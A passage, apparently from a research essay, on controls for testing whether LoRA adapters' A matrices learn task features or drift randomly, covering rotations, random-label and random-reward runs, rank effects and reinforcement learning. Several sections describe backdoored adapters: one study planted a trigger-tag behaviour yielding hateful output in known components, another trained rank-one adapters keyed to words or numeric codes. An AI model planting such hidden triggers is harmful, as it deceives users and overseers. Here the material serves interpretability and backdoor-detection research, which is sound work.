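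The analyst can also give the same adapter a large drift that is pure noise by drawing a random r × r rotation R and replacing A with RA and B with BRᵀ. The product BA stays the same, so the adapter behaves exactly as before. The rotation raises ρ to about 1.4, but the angles stay at zero and a refit to A_0 still recovers 100%.

Thinking Machines describe an invariance that provides another test case with a known answer. Under Adam with ε = 0, multiplying A's initial scale and learning rate by the same number p, and dividing α by p, leaves the course of training unchanged. A_0 and the drift both become p times as large, so ρ, the angles and the recovered shares should be the same in both runs. Weight decay must be off, because its effect depends on the learning rate.

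Training on scrambled labels makes A drift without the real task, but the model can memorise the labels, and A may then turn towards features that identify individual examples. Drawing a new random label each time an example appears prevents memorisation and leaves only the label frequencies to learn. For open-ended text, an analyst can pair each prompt with another prompt's response and reshuffle the pairs every epoch, although the model will still learn the style of the responses.

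In reinforcement learning, coin flips can replace the rewards. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sample several responses to each prompt and weight each response's gradient by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. With random rewards, these weights are unrelated to the responses, so the gradient averages to zero and there is nothing to memorise.

One source of bias remains. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, these methods discard updates that would move it further but keep those that would move it back. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Zhang and colleagues, which use batches of 128 prompts and mini-batches of 32, only the first of every four updates is free of this bias.

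Random labels and rewards determine why A drifts, but B may still come to depend on the features A drifts into. An analyst should therefore compare a real adapter's recovered share with this control's share, not with 100%.

### Controls in which A has to learn

If B is random and frozen, all the learning happens in A. To keep A's usual random start, the analyst can subtract the initial product sB_0A_0 from the frozen weights, so that the model begins unchanged. The adapter's effect is then sB_0(A_T − A_0)x, which comes entirely from A's drift.

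Even this doesn't guarantee functional change. If the task only requires adding a constant vector, A will learn to respond to the mean input, but A_0 with a refitted B could perform nearly as well. The refit would correctly classify most of the drift as noise drift, even though all the learning happened in A. A positive control for functional change needs a task that depends on a particular input direction.

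A single layer can provide a test case with an exact answer. Suppose the target change in the weights is buᵀ, which reads the input along u and writes to the output along b. The best rank-1 A is then a multiple of uᵀ for any inputs, by Zhu and colleagues' lemma for a frozen B. An analyst can train this layer on recorded activations and check whether each test detects that A has turned towards u.

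Starting A at zero also ensures that everything in it is learned, but several tests then stop working. ρ requires division by zero, and a zero matrix has no row space from which to measure angles. A refit to A_0 recovers 0% whatever A has learned, because no B can produce an output from a zero matrix. Comparisons with random matrices, activations and gradients still work.

The table gives predictions, not measurements. It assumes rank 16, 4,096 inputs, the default initialization, in which A starts random, and 1,000 Adam updates at a constant learning rate of 0.0002 without weight decay. The last column compares the drifts of two adapters that start from the same matrices and are trained on separate halves of the data.

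| Control | ρ | Angles to A_0 | Share recovered by A_0 with B refitted | Cosine between drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen | 0 | 0° | 100% | No drift |
| A frozen, then rotated with B rotated back | 1.4 | 0° | 100% | 0.5, or 0 without the part along A_0 |
| Labels or rewards redrawn at random | 0.7 | 35° | 67% if inputs spread evenly | About 0 |
| B random and frozen, A random at the start | 0.7 or more | 35° or more | From 0.4% to over 90%, depending on the task | Above 0 |
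| A zero at the start | Undefined | Undefined | 0% | Above 0 |

The rotated adapters have a cosine of 0.5 because both drifts include the removal of A_0.

### Reversed initialization

When Zhu and colleagues started A at zero and B at random, B rather than A reflected the seed. They plot the similarities for each layer without listing values, but say that the A matrices were less similar on average than in the corresponding ordinary runs. They are probably comparing the A matrices that started at zero with the B matrices that started at zero in ordinary runs, since ordinary A matrices with different seeds already have almost no similarity. They take the lower similarity as further evidence that B is more important.

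The paper's lemmas suggest another explanation. With B fixed, the best A consists of r random mixtures of the rows of the target change, not weighted by the inputs. An A learned from zero can therefore still differ between seeds. But if the target change has rank r or less, the lemma for fixed B predicts that A will generally have the same row space for every seed. With A fixed, the best B gives more weight to the target change's effect on strong activation directions. If a few directions dominate the inputs, B matrices from different seeds will tend to share these effects.

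The reversed start is a realistic control if B has a suitable scale. With orthonormal starting matrices and both matrices trained, the reversed adapters averaged 87.6 on GLUE at rank 8, compared with 87.7 for the usual order. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) finds in theory that the usual order learns stably and efficiently under Adam as layers become very wide, while the reversed order doesn't. The RoBERTa-large results show no such disadvantage, but it could appear in wider models.

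### Planting the learning in known rows

Masiak and colleagues planted a behaviour in known components of an adapter to test a method for finding it. A component is one row of A with the matching column of B, and each adapted matrix had 64 of them. They trained gemma-2-2b to respond to a trigger tag with a hateful message. Gradients from the trigger examples could update only the first few components in each matrix, while gradients from ordinary examples could update all of them.

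They then searched for a small set of components that was necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. When the trigger examples were restricted to eight components per matrix, a median of 98% of the components found were among those eight, compared with 12.5% by chance. When they were restricted to two, the figure was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. In adapters without this restriction, 11% of the components found were among the first eight, about the chance level.

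Knowing where the learning happened didn't show which components were enough to produce the behaviour. Keeping all the planted components and nothing else reproduced it in only two of eleven adapters, but keeping a smaller selection of them reproduced it in all eleven. Some planted components apparently suppressed the behaviour when the rest of the adapter was missing.

The same idea would work for A alone. An analyst could freeze fifteen rows of a rank-16 A, train the remaining row along with B, and check that at most one principal angle is above zero. Repeating the run with random labels would show how large that angle gets when there is nothing to learn.

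### Why rank-one adapters are hard

At rank 1, B can only rescale the single number Ax, so a task that needs a particular input feature needs a learned A. The one principal angle doesn't show whether the change in A matters. A random walk can turn the row by 35°, while a 5° turn was enough for the task's signal to dominate Ax in the first section's rank-1 example.

Rank 1 also fixes A's direction, apart from its sign, but Masiak and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the direction interpretable, because A's single row has to serve the whole fine-tuning task and may respond to several unrelated things. They also describe how a control changed the interpretation of a rank-one adapter. One group had linked a rotation of B to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more generally, but Isayama and colleagues (2026) then found the same rotation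 when training on benign data.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, by Ward, Riechers and Shai, is the most detailed attempt to interpret such adapters. They trained their Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct adapter for five epochs on reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1. The adapter covered all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of the 64 layers, so each token produced 448 values of Ax. On three reasoning benchmarks, the adapter achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, accuracy rose from 23% to 50% with the adapter and to 60% with full fine-tuning.

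For each value, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 contexts in the training data that activated it most strongly. A language model described them in at most ten words and judged whether they fitted a single clear meaning. It classified 22% of the adapter activations as cleanly monosemantic (having one specific interpretation), about the same rate as for neurons in the unadapted model's feed-forward layers. The adapter activations were more likely than those neurons to respond to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and phrases used in reasoning.

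They also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 values together. This kind of network breaks activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The language model classified 62% of the autoencoder's features as cleanly monosemantic.

To find out which parts of the adapter mattered, they set individual components to zero and measured the KL divergence from the full adapter. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, and feed-forward components mattered more than attention components. Removing all the attention components lowered benchmark scores but left them above the base model's. Removing all the feed-forward components lowered scores severely, and on one benchmark the model did worse than the base model.

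These ablations show that the adapter uses the components, but not that A learned its directions. Setting a component to zero also removes B's contribution, so it could do just as much damage if A had been frozen at its random initial values. Steering experiments, which add a component's output direction to the model's activations, also mainly test B, and their results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation size, and the model then often produced the word "Wait".

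### Whether readable activations show that A learned

The 22% figure has no baseline from A_0 or from random directions. The dataset is full of mathematics, so the top contexts for either might also share a theme. Adapter activations and neurons fall into different categories, which is suggestive, but a neuron isn't a random projection, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of training.

The autoencoder needs a baseline even more. 448 random projections retain a lot of information about the model's activations, and an autoencoder might extract readable features from them that were already in the base model.

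Running the same procedure on A_0x and A_Tx would settle this, provided both use the same recorded inputs and the language model isn't told which is which. With 448 directions, the standard error of a 22% rate is about 2 points. If A_0 also scored about 22%, readability would be no evidence that A had learned, whereas a score of 5% would clearly show that training had made the directions more readable. Adding an A trained on scrambled text would show whether noisy movement towards strong activation directions could explain the gain.

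A check that needs less compute is the correlation between A_0x and A_Tx across tokens for each adapted matrix. If it is close to 1, both directions have nearly the same top contexts, so the description of A_T is a description of the random seed. At rank 1, the square of this correlation is also the share of the input-dependent output that A_0 recovers with a refitted B and a bias.

There is already good evidence that A learned in some rank-one adapters. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes 48 adapters with known backdoors, 32 that respond to a word such as "Norway" and 16 that respond to a three-digit code. The word adapters produced their planted response to 97.7% of held-out trigger prompts and 2.0% of control sentences.

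A language model trained to write text that activates a given direction wrote sixteen short samples from each adapter's A. For the word adapters, 69% of the samples named the trigger when only the better sign of A was counted, and 35% did when both signs were. Fewer than 2% named another adapter's trigger. A's random initial values had no connection to the trigger, so A must have acquired this direction in training.

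For the numeric triggers, none of the samples named the code, yet these adapters responded to 95.3% of held-out prompts containing their own code and 0.1% of prompts containing other codes. An unreadable direction is therefore not good evidence that A is still random. Measuring ρ, the angle and the refit to A_0 on these adapters would be a useful way to try the tests, because their triggers are known.

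Higher-rank adapters may present the same difficulty. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that a LoRA adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On nearly all the tasks, the cosines were almost always close to 1 or −1, so each adapter effectively wrote along a single output direction. The cosines leave out the size of each vector, and their absolute values also leave out the sign. A test of A should examine both, because A controls them once the output direction is fixed.

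### Higher ranks

A higher rank gives B more random features to combine, so learning in A should matter less. But if gradient noise dominates, the size of the drift won't show this, because ρ should be roughly the same at every rank. Under the default initialization, the random-walk estimate of ρ doesn't depend on rank, and Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

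Early loss curves won't show it either. Thinking Machines found that adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same speed at first. They explain that LoRA averages the contributions of r rows, and that before A has moved, each row has the same expected contribution. Later, the lower-rank adapters fell behind, starting with the lowest.

All of those runs trained A. Repeating them with A frozen would show whether learning A delays the point at which a low-rank adapter falls behind. The gap between frozen and trained A should be large at rank 1 and narrow as the rank rises. Thinking Machines covered ranks from 1 to 512 but didn't measure A's drift at any of them.

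### Longer training

Longer training makes a random A appear less random on the geometric tests. If A's updates follow a random walk at a constant learning rate of 0.0002, its predicted overlap with the initial row space falls from 0.67 after 1,000 updates to 0.17 after 10,000, even though A has learned nothing.

The comparison between two halves of the data should instead become more sensitive as training continues. Suppose 3% of each entry's typical gradient is steady and identical in both halves, and the rest is independent noise. Because steady drift builds up faster than noise, the expected cosine between the drifts is about 0.08 after 100 updates, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.90 after 10,000. If the cosine stays near zero in a long run, then probably either the two halves share little signal for training A, or training has reached different solutions for A in each half.

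Real gradients don't always fade as training continues. Masiak and colleagues trained adapters for 3,939 updates, and in one run the median gradient norm rose from 0.66 in the first third to 1.46 in the last. With their learning-rate schedule and the default initialization, a random walk would give a ρ of about 0.64 on layers with 2,304 inputs, so a measured ρ of that size from such a run would not be evidence of learning.

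### Reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. They argue that when training uses one reward per response, each response provides only about one bit of information. By that estimate, their run on the MATH dataset provided about 320,000 bits, from about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

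B alone has about 1.4 million parameters, so the adapter would have enough capacity even with A frozen. But with a frozen rank-1 A, each B receives only one number per token, computed with random weights, and more parameters in B can't restore information that this number lacks. A frozen-A run at rank 1 would therefore be a much stronger test of whether reinforcement learning needs a learned A.

A apparently didn't need to be trained at rank 32. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. LoRA-FA, which freezes A, averaged 43.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for ordinary LoRA, 44.9% for full fine-tuning and 40.5% before training. VeRA, which freezes random versions of both matrices and trains only scaling vectors, averaged 40.7%.

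The tie between frozen and trained A is only weak evidence that learning A has no benefit. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,024 training steps, a random walk from the default initialization would give a ρ of only about 2% on layers with 1,536 inputs, although steps all in the same direction could raise it to about 70%. Ordinary LoRA may therefore have been close to frozen-A training. The benchmark gain was also only two points, so a benefit from learning A would be hard to detect.

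The same study found that rank-1 adapters did much worse, which conflicts with the result from Thinking Machines. One possible reason is that Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each rank, while Yin, Wu and colleagues used the same settings for every method in their main comparison. The models and training algorithms also differed.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses an even smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one trainable parameter. Its input directions are fixed, but they come from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights. TinyLoRA could therefore show that reinforcement learning works without learned input directions, but not that random directions are good enough.

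Zhang and colleagues included a more useful control for the choice of directions. Besides adapters that started at singular vectors of W_0, they trained two whose orthonormal starting rows had no connection to W_0, one using cosine waves and the other a randomly generated wavelet basis. Both remained dissimilar to the leading and trailing singular vectors, so there was no sign that reinforcement learning pulled A towards either set. Both beat standard LoRA on most benchmarks, although the adapter that started at the leading singular vectors did best overall.

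These measurements compare A with the singular vectors of W_0, not with its own A_0. Liu and colleagues came closer by tracking how the adapter's input space rotated under reinforcement learning, but only from step 5. No published study appears to have measured A's full drift from a random A_0 during reinforcement learning, or compared it with a run on random rewards. The two runs should use the same A_0, learning rates and number of updates, and store A in 32-bit precision. At a learning rate of 0.00001, ρ would probably be only a few percent in the random-reward run. If real rewards gave about the same ρ, the analyst would still need to compare the drift across halves of the data, because a small learned change along a strong activation direction might not show up in ρ.
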